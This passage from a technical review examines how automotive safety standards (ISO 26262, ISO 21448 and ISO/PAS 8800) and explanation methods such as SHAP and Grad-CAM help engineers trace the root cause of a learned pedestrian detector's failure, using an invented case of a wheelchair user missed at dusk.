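- somebody made the second set of labels by shifting the first set by a constant offset, so the two sets are not independent.

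Engineers can find all of these without interpreting any weights, because they concern decisions that people made. But the examples are invented, and a shared data set is only a possible cause of shared misses. Checking it would require further work, such as comparing the rate at which both networks miss the same image with the product of their separate miss rates.

### The assessments by Salay and colleagues

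Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, searched the ten parts of the 2011 edition for places where a learned component would need different treatment from other software. They found five: hazard identification; faults and failure modes; the use of training sets; the level at which developers use machine learning; and the required software techniques.

For the last of these, they took the 75 techniques in part 6 and examined the 34 that apply to single software units. They sorted each technique into one of three groups:

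| Group | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it is | Analysis of boundary values | It looks only at inputs and outputs |
| Usable as it is | Fault injection | Testers can break links in the network or change weights at random |
| Usable after adaptation | Walk-through | People cannot read a network as they read code |
| Not applicable | No multiple use of variable names | A learned model has no counterpart |

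About 40% of the unit techniques were not applicable. Salay and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards languages such as C and Java, which also excludes other mature ways of programming. Radlak and colleagues summarise the same work more favourably, saying that developers could use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques.

Neither percentage is much help in judging whether failures can be traced, because that depends on which techniques still apply. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) lists seven highly recommended techniques that need adaptation at ASIL D, the highest level. They include inspection and static code analysis, the techniques that lead an engineer to a particular line of code. The two safety experts interviewed for the paper would move requirements from the finished network to its architecture and training. Engineers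 could then look for a failure's cause in the training process, although two interviews are weak evidence for changing a standard.

The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki is more thorough. They took every requirement in part 6, restated it for learned software, judged how far it applied, and proposed new wording where it did not. They also measured the effect of two obstacles, a missing specification and a model that people cannot interpret. For each ASIL, written a, the score is

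S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m,a) / Σ R(m,a)

where the sums run over all methods m of one kind. R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one, and C is 1 if the method still works despite the obstacle and 0 if it does not. With two highly recommended methods and one recommended, of which only one highly recommended method still works, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

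| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, model not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The second row is the most useful result in either assessment. Testing can show that the detector misses wheelchair users at dusk, and it is hardly affected when nobody can interpret the model. Verification, which includes inspecting a design against its specification, loses about three quarters of its weight. Verification methods are also the ones that would help someone find the part to modify. The scores depend on two people's judgement of each method, so they are better read as rough proportions.

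Salay and colleagues were less worried about failure analysis. In 2017 they argued that learned components have their own kinds of fault, for instance in the training set, but only one kind of failure, a wrong output for some input. Since most software fails in that way, they concluded that the existing rules on failure analysis apply. This is reasonable for listing failure modes but less convincing for causes, because it is difficult to connect a fault in the training set with one wrong output. As the same paper explains, this is hard because training again on the same data may give a network that behaves similarly but has quite different internal structure.

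### Recommendations and what became of them

The two assessments recommended changes that would make some causes easier to find. One was to specify behaviour partially where nobody can specify it completely. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian. This is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, as somebody sitting in a wheelchair shows. Developers can also require an invariance:

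F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Here F is the detector's output and g is a change that should not affect it, such as lower light. If the detector marks the wheelchair user in a daylight image but misses the same person when engineers darken the image, it has violated a written requirement. The engineers would still not know why the detector failed, but they could compare the failure with a requirement that a person wrote, as with the braking threshold of 30 metres.

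Another proposal was a decision gate that would require developers to check whether ordinary programming could meet a safety requirement, and to use machine learning only if it could not. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs learning, while "detect obstacles within 10 metres" may not, given suitable sensors such as radar. A car that brakes for any obstacle does not need to recognise a wheelchair, and developers could trace failures in its code by conventional methods. It might also brake unnecessarily, so replacing the pedestrian requirement with this stricter one works only if the extra braking is acceptable.

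The list of main changes in the 2018 edition does not mention machine learning. Some of the ideas appeared in other documents instead. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes several that appear in ISO/PAS 8800, the later specification for AI in road vehicles.

| Recommendation | Situation since then |
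|---|---|
| Treat harm without a malfunction as a hazard | ISO 21448 covers it separately |
| Specify training data and link them to requirements | ISO/PAS 8800 covers the life cycle of data sets and these links |
| Look for faults specific to machine learning | ISO/PAS 8800 includes safety analysis of the AI system and its data |
| State techniques by their intent | ISO 26262 keeps its tables, but clause 4.3 of part 2 lets developers substitute other methods if they give a rationale |
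| Discourage end-to-end learning, in which one network goes from sensors to steering | Not among the main changes of 2018 |
| Use learning only where programming cannot do the job | Not among the main changes of 2018 |

The 2018 text of part 9 remains in force. ISO marked it for revision in July 2024 and registered the project for a new edition that October. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), still cites Salay and Czarnecki for the gaps in the standard's coverage of learned components.

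### Hazards without a malfunction

A detector can miss a person even when every part of the car works as its developers released it. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a page for users of the company's safety software, reproduces a note from the standard's vocabulary that allows for this: an error can result from "unforeseen operating conditions" as well as from a fault. But the standard covers only malfunctions, so its analyses may leave out such an error.

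ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), fills this gap. It covers what Shinde and colleagues call "correct but inadequate function", as well as foreseeable misuse by drivers. The analyst looks for functional insufficiencies rather than faults, and for the triggering conditions that turn these insufficiencies into hazardous behaviour.

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers the search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. After analysts identify the triggering conditions, including those that involve misuse, they estimate under clause 7.4 whether the system's response is acceptable. Clause 8 then lists possible remedies: modifying the system, restricting the function, handing control to the driver and addressing misuse (ISO, 2022). The clause ends with an update to the specification and design, so the next version can use what the analysts learned.

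Abbaspour and colleagues name several principles that manufacturers can use to decide whether a risk is acceptable, among them that a new system should be at least as good as the existing one, or that its benefits should outweigh the risks it adds. Developers turn the chosen principle into targets for classes of scenarios. An example in their paper is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If events occur independently at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none over a distance d is e^(−rd). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a test fleet would need to drive about three million kilometres without an event to support the target with 95% confidence, and doing so need not show anyone how the network recognises people.

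ISO (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, included an annex on "implications for off-line training", meaning training that finishes before the component goes into use. The annex was informative, so it offered guidance but set no requirements. Annex D of the 2022 edition covers the analysis of off-line training. An analyst who follows it would at least look at the data and labels.

### The missed wheelchair under both standards

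Under ISO 26262, the engineers would check the camera, the computer, the brakes and the code. They would confirm that the weights in the car match the released version, and a replay would give the same score of 0.31. If they find nothing wrong, they can report no malfunction, and the standard gives them little reason to investigate further.

One could argue that the miss is an ordinary systematic failure, to be investigated under ISO 26262, because the network was supposed to detect pedestrians and failed to do so. Salay and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2017, when they counted flaws in a training set as faults. The more recent papers put weaknesses in perception under ISO 21448. The choice matters in practice because the aim under ISO 26262 is to remove faults, while ISO 21448 allows an insufficiency to remain if its risk is low enough.

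Under ISO 21448, an analyst should ideally have listed "wheelchair user at dusk" as a potential triggering condition before release. Engineers can test this fairly easily by staging four scenes, with a walking person and a wheelchair user, each by day and at dusk. If the network misses only the wheelchair user at dusk, the triggering condition is the combination. If nobody thought of it before the accident, the manufacturer can add it during operation, which clause 13 covers, and repeat the evaluation.

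This improves on "no malfunction" because the manufacturer learns when the car is dangerous, but not which part of the network or its training to modify. The functional insufficiency would probably be recorded as "low detection performance for wheelchair users in poor light", which restates the test result. The manufacturer could apply the remedies in clause 8 without knowing a more specific cause, by fitting a more sensitive camera, switching the function off in poor light or warning the driver to take over.

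ISO 21448 therefore does not seem to require anyone to explain why the network is weak in that condition. Salay and Czarnecki similarly observed in 2018 that the draft dealt with performance limits in hazard analysis and testing but had no software development requirements comparable to part 6 of ISO 26262. Engineers who choose to retrain will need some idea of the cause, if only to decide which images to collect, though a successful retest would not prove that idea right.

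### A perception component that ISO 26262 rates as not safety-relevant

Some learned components never undergo the analyses in ISO 26262. The standard rates each hazardous event by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the situation occurs) and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest for the driver to control). Together, these ratings determine an ASIL from A to D, or QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality work is enough.

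Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component has to recognise whether the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, the component places it on the motorway, and the driver accepts the offer to let go. The car then leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. They rated this event under both standards:

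| Standard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | S2 | E2 | C2 | QM, no safe state needed |
| ISO 21448 | S2 | Not used | C2 | Residual risk assessment needed |

They explain the QM rating by the driver's responsibility for using the feature only where it is safe. Under the rating table, the QM rating also depends on exposure, since the same severity and controllability would give ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. Under ISO 21448, further assessment is needed whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, even if the situation is rare.

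The same gap could affect the pedestrian detector. A manufacturer might rate the miss at dusk S3 because it can kill, E2 because it is rare, and C1 because an attentive driver can easily brake, which would again give QM. If the manufacturer stopped there, nobody would have to carry out the safety analyses that ISO 26262 requires for ASIL-rated hazards. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore argue for a full SOTIF analysis of every AI perception component, whatever its rating, and for applying ISO/PAS 8800 wherever that analysis finds a hazard.

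Their own search for a cause stops early, though. They drew a cause tree, which works down from the collision much as a fault tree does, and traced one branch to a "latent learning problem". They call the ends of such trees root causes, but this one is only a category of cause. The fault could lie in the data, the labels or the training process, and an engineer could not correct it without investigating further.

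They derive a remedy that does not require that investigation. For the example, they assume that the risk is too high and require the car to use diverse sensors to check that it is on a suitable road. One of the more detailed requirements is that the car must alert the driver and slow down if the component's confidence falls below 0.80. If undesired events still occur too often in tests, developers tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the threshold to 0.85. The car would then hand back control more often, but the learning problem could remain in the network.

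## ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle systems that contain AI. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can produce faster than a full standard. It covers causes more directly than the other two standards do. Its contents list includes definitions related to root causes, a subclause on "error concepts, fault models and causal models", and a clause on the safety analysis of AI systems.

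The introduction also explains that the requirements are general because AI has too many uses in vehicles, and the technology changes too quickly, for ISO to prescribe the process or the product in detail. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore concentrates on principles that help a manufacturer build an assurance case for its own project.

### The cause-and-effect chain in clause 6.7

Clause 6.7.1 describes how an AI system comes to behave dangerously. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, quote its central statement: an "AI triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency", which results in an AI error, and the error can spread through the AI system. With a root cause added at the top, the accident at dusk might look like this:

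```
Root cause                 Hardly any training images of wheelchair users at dusk
   ↓
Functional insufficiency   The network detects wheelchair users poorly in low light
   ↓   ← triggering condition: a wheelchair user crosses at dusk
AI error                   Score of 0.31, nobody marked
   ↓
Spread                     The braking software receives no detection
   ↓
Hazardous behaviour        The car does not slow down
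```

A fault, such as a memory defect that changes some of the weights, could take the place of the insufficiency. Because the chain allows for both, investigators can describe the miss without first deciding whether it falls under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448.

Clause 6.7.2 is about root cause classes. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar for engineers, list three sources of functional insufficiencies in AI components, which probably correspond closely to these classes:

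| Source of the insufficiency | Clause that covers it | Possible example in the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 9 | The list of road users omits wheelchair users |
| Design | 10 | Training favoured average accuracy over rare cases |
| Data | 11 | Few dusk images, or missing labels |

A manufacturer can tell from the classes which team should investigate, but the classes are broad. Too few images and missing labels both count as data problems, though the first requires new recordings and the second relabelling.

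Clause 6.7.3 classifies errors by their impact on safety. Failing to detect a person in front of the car would rank above failing to detect one behind a fence, even if both errors had the same cause. The classification helps a manufacturer decide which errors to investigate first, but it does not identify their causes.

### Burton's causal model

The chain closely resembles the one in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), which builds on the concepts of fault, error and failure from Avižienis and colleagues. In Burton's account, limitations in the training data or the network's architecture cause insufficiencies in the trained model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose these insufficiencies, and the model produces a wrong output. A safety-related failure occurs only if post-processing, such as a plausibility check, does not compensate for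 the wrong output and the system can then act unsafely.

Burton defines safe behaviour as a contract: whenever an input meets a set of assumptions, the output must meet a set of guarantees. The measured failure rate is

λ = (inputs that meet the assumptions but break the guarantees) / (inputs that meet the assumptions)

and the system is acceptable if 1 − λ exceeds a chosen criterion. Suppose the detector breaks its guarantees on 20 of 100,000 test images. Then λ is 0.0002, and the detector passes a criterion of 0.999. But if 10 of those 20 failures fall among the only 40 images of wheelchair users at dusk, the detector fails a quarter of the time in exactly the situation of the accident.

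For this reason, Burton does not consider a failure rate sufficient evidence. He combines it with three other kinds: tests for particular insufficiencies, including tests of how errors are distributed across the inputs; measures that catch errors during operation; and measures taken during design. Analysts can work forwards from possible insufficiencies, as in FMEA, or backwards from a particular failure to its causes. Burton warns that a lack of explainability can limit "the causal analysis itself".

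An example analysis of a pedestrian detector gives two separate explanations for missed people:

| Insufficiency | Cause | Remedy in design | Remedy in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of robustness | Deep networks react to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images) | Robustness certificates |
| Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification, and too many cases for people to oversee | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |

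Either row could explain the missed wheelchair. The analysis covers what to do about each cause, but not how to find out which one caused the miss.

Burton proposed that ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 refer to a causal model of this kind, and ISO/PAS 8800 does propose one. The master's thesis *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports that Burton also chairs the ISO working group responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. Burton's paper is unlikely to be the model's only source, because ISO also mentions concepts from an annex of ISO 21448, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing driving automation, describes a similar cause-and-effect model behind that standard.

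### Requirements and information

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld count 49 requirements in ISO/PAS 8800, all in clauses 7 to 15. The causal model in clause 6.7 is therefore background, and becomes binding only where a later clause depends on it. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists requirements from clauses 9 to 12. Together with the other sources, this gives the following picture:

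| Place | What it contributes to finding causes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | Chain, root cause classes, error classes | Concepts |
| 9 | Each refined safety requirement traces to a requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption or a critical scenario, or else to a potential influencing factor or root cause | Requirement |
| 10 | Safety analysis of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements | Requirement |
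| 11 | Analysis of gaps and flaws in the datasets and of their root causes | Requirement |
| 13.3 | Identification of AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies | Requirement |
| 13.4.3 | Fault trees, FMEA and other techniques | Choice of methods |
| 14 | Renewed approval of a modified AI system before it returns to operation | Requirement |
| Annexes A to H | Explainability, a worked STPA example, software units within networks | Information |

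The wording of clause 10 matters most for the detector. A manufacturer has to analyse the network's outputs, but could argue that analysing fifty million weights is not reasonably practicable. Annex F describes how to identify software units within a neural network, which might make that analysis more feasible, but manufacturers do not have to follow it.

Following Clause 9 can leave useful evidence for investigators. Mickle and Nelson give the example of requiring that the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row stay below one in a million per hour. Developers may be unable to compute this probability, so they refine the requirement, for instance by also requiring enough diversity in the types of pedestrians. After the accident, investigators could check whether those types included wheelchair users.

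### What clause 13 requires of a safety analysis

According to Abbaspour and colleagues' summary of clause 13, the analysis has three aims: to detect faults and errors that could violate AI safety requirements, to analyse their underlying causes, and to support measures against them. This comes closer than anything in ISO 21448 to requiring analysts to find causes, but it only requires analysis, so they can comply by giving a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

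Subclause 13.4.2 covers safety analysis based on test results. For example, if most missed detections in testing involve wheelchair users at dusk, the analyst can try to explain that pattern before anyone is hurt. This is Burton's backward analysis, starting from failures that developers find during validation.

The techniques include fault trees, event trees, FMEA and HAZOP, which engineers already use for other systems, as well as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and Bayesian networks. An STPA analyst draws the system as a set of controllers and the things they control, looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out scenarios that could cause them. In the braking system, one unsafe action is "no brake command although a person is ahead", and one scenario is that the software treats the road as clear because the detector marked nobody. This takes the analyst about as far as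 event A2 in the fault tree. Annex E contains an STPA example, whose last analytical step in ISO's August 2024 draft is to identify causal scenarios.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of possible causes and effects with probabilities attached. Because it can represent several candidate causes of one miss together, it is the most promising technique on the list for choosing between them, if someone can supply the probabilities.

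### Safety analysis of datasets

The strongest requirement on causes concerns data. According to Hawkins, work on a dataset must include safety analyses that identify potential insufficiencies, "their root causes" and their potential to violate AI safety requirements. Subclause 11.4.3 covers these analyses. Mickle and Nelson explain that the results then inform countermeasures and metrics for judging whether the countermeasures work.

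*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends HAZOP for finding labelling errors and gaps in coverage, such as missing images of pedestrians at night. But it also notes that HAZOP takes a lot of labour, depends on expert judgement and gives only qualitative results.

Hawkins applies the data clauses to a network that detects stop signs. The developers have about 52,000 images of German roads, covering 43 classes of sign. One requirement is that the images represent every viable combination of six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They also log their design decisions and the reasons for them, which an investigator could later use.

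The example identifies a gap and a countermeasure, but it does not show that the gap would have caused missed signs. Such gaps are also weak evidence after an accident because they are common. The six features have three or four values each, giving up to 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 if combinations are counted separately for each sign class. Even if many of these are not viable, a dataset of 52,000 images will leave many combinations rare or absent. Investigators who look for a gap will therefore find one near almost any failure, whether or not it was the cause.

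### Machine-learning FMEA and component fault and deficiency trees

Engineers developed fault trees and FMEA for conventional systems, and have had to adapt them to learned components. In Torc's machine-learning FMEA, which covers the steps of development, a row for the braking system could read:

| Process step | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Present control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
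| Data collection | Hardly any wheelchair users at dusk | Detector may miss them, car may not brake | Recording drives ended before sunset | Count of images by type of road user | Count by type and light level, record at dusk, retrain, test |

In an FMEA of the detector itself, "too few training images" was listed as a cause, but this was a guess. Here the shortage is the failure mode, which anyone can confirm by counting the images. Its cause is a decision about recording drives, which anyone can confirm from the schedule. The effect is now the uncertain entry, because nobody has established that the shortage makes the detector miss people.

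Siemens has adapted the fault tree in a similar way. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, with connections through which failures arrive from other components and pass on to the next. Component fault and deficiency trees add functional insufficiencies, here called deficiencies, and their triggering conditions. For the detector, one might look like this:

```
Detector marks nobody although a person is ahead
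└─ OR
   ├─ Failure from the camera: the image does not show the person
   ├─ Fault: a memory defect has changed the weights
   └─ AND
      ├─ Deficiency: poor detection of wheelchair users in low light
      └─ Triggering condition: a wheelchair user crosses at dusk
```

The AND gate is justified here because an insufficiency leads to harm only when something triggers it. The gate also lets a manufacturer roughly estimate how often this branch produces a miss and use that figure to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For example, if a car meets a wheelchair user at dusk once in 10,000 hours, and the detector misses a quarter of these users, the branch produces a miss about once in 40,000 hours.

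However, the deficiency is still the lowest event on its branch. An analyst who adds "few images" and "missing labels" below it has the same problem as with TR 5469, because nobody knows which gate connects them. The tree improves the explanation of when the detector fails more than the explanation of why it has the deficiency.

### Field data, retraining and re-approval

Clause 14 covers the period after release, including field data collection (14.7), risk evaluation in the field (14.8.1), countermeasures (14.8.2), and retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment (14.8.3). Clause 14.5 also requires manufacturers to re-evaluate the assurance case periodically. Abbaspour and colleagues add that manufacturers need ways to respond to unacceptable risks.

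Priyadershi and colleagues derive a criterion of "fault localisation" for incident investigations, partly from clause 14.8, and report that it follows the text directly. For the dusk accident, localisation could mean showing that the network missed the person and that the camera and the software that uses the network's output worked properly. That narrows the search considerably, but a manufacturer could then go straight to retraining the network with more dusk images. If the new network passes its tests, it can gain approval without anyone knowing why the old one failed.

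What investigators can find out also depends on what data the manufacturer collects. A count of emergency stops per million kilometres would help evaluate field risk, but it wouldn't let engineers replay any individual stop. Clause 11 at least makes it easier to go back to the training data, because it requires developers to manage and maintain datasets and to link dataset requirements to AI safety requirements.

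### Explainability in Annex D

Annex D lists explainability among twelve safety-related properties of AI systems. Mickle and Nelson reproduce its table, which gives the scope of each property. Robustness and predictability apply to the model and the system, while explainability applies to the process. Maintainability, which includes analysability in ISO/IEC 25010, applies to the organisation and the process.

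These scopes suggest that ISO intends explanations as a tool for developers, for example to check which parts of an image affect a score, and does not expect the network itself to be explainable or easy to diagnose. The August 2024 draft has sections on saliency maps, which show these parts, and on interpretable latent features, which are internal values that people can understand. Both sections are in Annex G, which, like Annex D, is informative.

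A manufacturer can still make explainability a requirement. According to Mickle and Nelson, the properties in Annex D may call for AI safety requirements, and clause 9 mentions interfaces that support verification, with explainability as an example. The braking system might then have to output intermediate results along with its marks. But the manufacturer chooses whether to require this, and a detector without such an interface could still conform.

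### Choosing between two candidate root causes

Suppose the investigators of the dusk accident inspect the training data and find two flaws. The collection has only 12 images of wheelchair users at dusk, and in 7 of them the annotators drew no box around the person, so training treated the person as background. Both flaws fit the chain in clause 6.7.1 equally well, because the triggering condition, the insufficiency and the error are the same in either case.

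The investigators could separate the two by retraining. They would correct the labels, add images, do both or do neither, train several networks each way, and replay the dusk image. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of networks that miss the person:

| | Labels unchanged | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No images added | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Images added | 0.8 | 0.1 |

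Correcting the labels lowers the share by 0.7 and adding images lowers it by only 0.1, so the missing labels would be the main root cause. A Bayesian network with these two causes would need the same four figures as its probabilities. The technique in clause 13 can therefore represent the answer, but the investigators have to find it by experiment.

None of the requirements listed above makes them do so. Priyadershi and colleagues find that the techniques in clause 9.5.4 include counterfactual analysis, which considers what would have happened if something had been different. That subclause is about restricting wrong outputs when developers derive requirements, so it is not a procedure for investigating accidents. Their own criteria include distinguishing root causes from symptoms, but they describe this as implied by clauses 6.7.2 and 13.4.2, not as a verbatim requirement.

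The evidence investigators need depends on what counts as causal. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret causal evidence as evidence of what happens when somebody deliberately changes one thing, but acknowledge that engineers also use "causal" for a well-reasoned account. Under their interpretation, investigators would need something like the retraining experiment, and it matters whether explanation methods can establish the chain with less effort. If a well-reasoned account is enough, a sensible FMEA row would do. The requirement to "identify" errors, faults and insufficiencies fits this weaker interpretation at least as well, so a manufacturer could probably conform by naming either flaw.

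### Revision and use in industry

ISO has decided to revise ISO/PAS 8800, but its catalogue gives no date or list of changes. The catalogue lists the status as "International Standard to be revised", which is the general name of that stage and doesn't show that the next edition will be a full standard. A PAS often precedes a full standard, and ISO's rules limit its life to six years, so ISO will have to convert this one or withdraw it by the end of 2030.

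Few manufacturers seem to apply ISO/PAS 8800 formally so far. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld held a first round of interviews with twelve industry professionals and researchers, most of them in Sweden. They found that some interviewees knew of the document, usually without practical experience of it, and that the interviewees' organisations largely lacked formal ways of conforming to it. They suggest that a future edition include guidance for teams that release software continuously. Such teams may replace a network several times a year, which would leave investigators less time to explain a failure before the next version is on the road.

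## Explanation methods tested against the road vehicle standards

Retraining dozens of networks to choose between two candidate causes takes a lot of computation, so investigators would rather apply an explanation method to the network they already have. In June 2026, Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA examined whether such methods can supply the evidence that safety standards require. They derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a University of York guide to assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. The criteria cover seven stages of a system's life, including hazard identification, data management and incident investigation.

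The paper scores six classes of explanation method only on the type of output they produce, so a method that names a root cause passes a criterion that requires one, even if it names the wrong cause. The paper describes a pass as necessary but not sufficient for complying with a standard.

### Pearl's three levels

The scoring depends on what counts as causal evidence. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about causes into three levels:

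| Level | Pearl's example | Question about the dusk accident |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | How often does the network miss people in dark images? |
| Intervention (doing) | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | If engineers darken an image, will the network miss the person? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would the network have marked this person in better light? |

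Information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Suppose a manufacturer has records of many drives past wheelchair users, half at dusk and half by day. The network misses 10% of the wheelchair users at dusk and 1% by day, whether or not the headlights are on. The headlights are on in 90% of the dusk drives and 10% of the daytime drives. The miss rate is therefore 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1% with headlights on and 1.9% with them off, so the headlights seem to make the detector much worse even though they have no effect on it.

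To calculate what switching them on would do, Pearl's method weights each time of day by its share of all drives:

P(miss | do(on)) = Σ P(miss | on, time) · P(time) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 5.5%

The result for "off" is also 5.5%, so the headlights have no effect, provided that time of day is the only thing that influences both headlights and misses. The records are not enough to confirm that assumption. Pearl says of a diagram with the same structure that the answer depends entirely on the assumptions drawn into it.

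Counterfactual questions are usually the hardest to answer. For example, we cannot observe how a patient who took aspirin would have fared without it. These questions are easier to answer for a frozen network, because engineers can brighten the same image and run the network again. This method does not work for questions about the training data.

### Why a ranked list is not a chain of causes

SHAP is the method researchers recommend most often for automated driving, according to Priyadershi and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features of one case one at a time, and records how the expected prediction changes. Since the order matters, it averages these changes over all possible orders. The features' contributions add up to the difference between the average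 and the actual prediction.

Suppose engineers build a small model that predicts the risk of a miss in the drives above. It ignores the headlights and predicts 10% at dusk and 1% by day, or 5.5% on average. For a drive at dusk with headlights on, SHAP has 4.5 percentage points to divide:

| Way of handling a feature not yet revealed | Dusk | Headlights on |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: estimate it from the features already revealed | +2.7 | +1.8 |
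| Interventional: draw it at random from all drives | +4.5 | 0 |

The conditional version credits the headlights because they usually indicate dusk, although the model never uses them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way but often approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the approximation is conceptually right and the definition wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, also considers the interventional version natural for debugging, and says authors should state which version they computed.

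The interventional version of SHAP describes what happens when somebody changes the model's inputs, so SHAP is not purely associational. But its output is still a list, such as "Dusk +4.5, headlights 0". The list leaves out the steps between darkness and the missing brake command that the chain in clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800 would include, and a more careful implementation of SHAP would not add them.

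### Five other kinds of explanation

Grad-CAM produces a heat map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aᵏ in the last convolutional layer, which are grids of values that roughly indicate where in the image the network has found certain patterns. They weight each map by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and add them up:

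heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only regions that raise the score. This limits its use in explaining why a person was missed. If the dark background lowered the score to 0.31, the map for "person" would not show it. Selvaraju and colleagues found the maps useful for identifying bias in a dataset, which could give an investigator a lead.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have altered the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for an input x′ that brings the output f(x′) to a target y′ while staying close to the original x, by minimising

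λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures distance and λ is raised until the output is close enough to the target. In one of their examples, a person would have had an average predicted score if their law school entrance exam score had been 34. With images, the smallest change may be faint noise across thousands of pixels, which lifts the detector's score past 0.50 without telling anyone anything about wheelchairs. Despite the name, the method does not use a causal model, and its inventors acknowledge that it naively treats variables as independent.

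A structural causal model is a diagram of variables and arrows, with an equation for how each variable depends on those that point to it. In the headlights example, arrows would run from time of day to both headlights and misses. People can draw the diagram from what they know, or a program can try to infer it from data.

Causal tracing can locate where information passes through a network by changing the network's internal values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applies it to a language model, GPT-2 XL, using 1,000 factual prompts. The procedure adds noise to the words naming the subject, then restores internal values from a noise-free run one at a time. Without noise, the model gave the correct word an average probability of 27.0%. With noise, restoring the single most influential value at the end of the subject's name brought the average back to 19.5%. The procedure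 can't identify which training examples the information came from.

Language traces are explanations that the driving model itself generates in words. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and produces a planned path and a sentence such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane". The detector in the braking system has no such output, so this method would require a different kind of component.

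### Criteria and scores

Each method receives S (satisfied), P (partly satisfied) or F (failed) on each criterion, worth 2, 1 and 0 points. Three of the criteria illustrate the differences:

| Criterion | Evidence needed | SHAP | Structural causal model | Language trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, hazard identification | Directed links from cause to effect | F | S | F |
| D1, data management | A signal about the distribution of the data | F | S | F |
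| I1, incident investigation | A named root cause | F | S | P |

Incident investigation has four criteria, I1 to I4, which include fault localisation and separating root causes from symptoms.

For each stage, the study compares the best causal method with the best of the others:

gap = (best causal score − best other score) / maximum score

For hazard identification, the gap between structural causal models and the best other method is (8 − 3)/8, or about 62%. The gap is 50% for both incident investigation and data management. Structural causal models have full marks for incident investigation, so the best other method must have 4 points out of 8. Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%, and only these three stages meet that threshold. At the other four stages, other methods are comparable or good enough. Structural causal models and language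 traces both score 4 out of 6 for monitoring during operation. SHAP is acceptable for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM for verification alone.

### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues also tried three of the methods on one of NVIDIA's own driving models. They took 1,996 recorded clips and altered the images in seven ways: brightening, darkening, Gaussian noise, fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors. They measured how far the planned path moved. Because they made the alterations themselves, they knew the true cause in every case.

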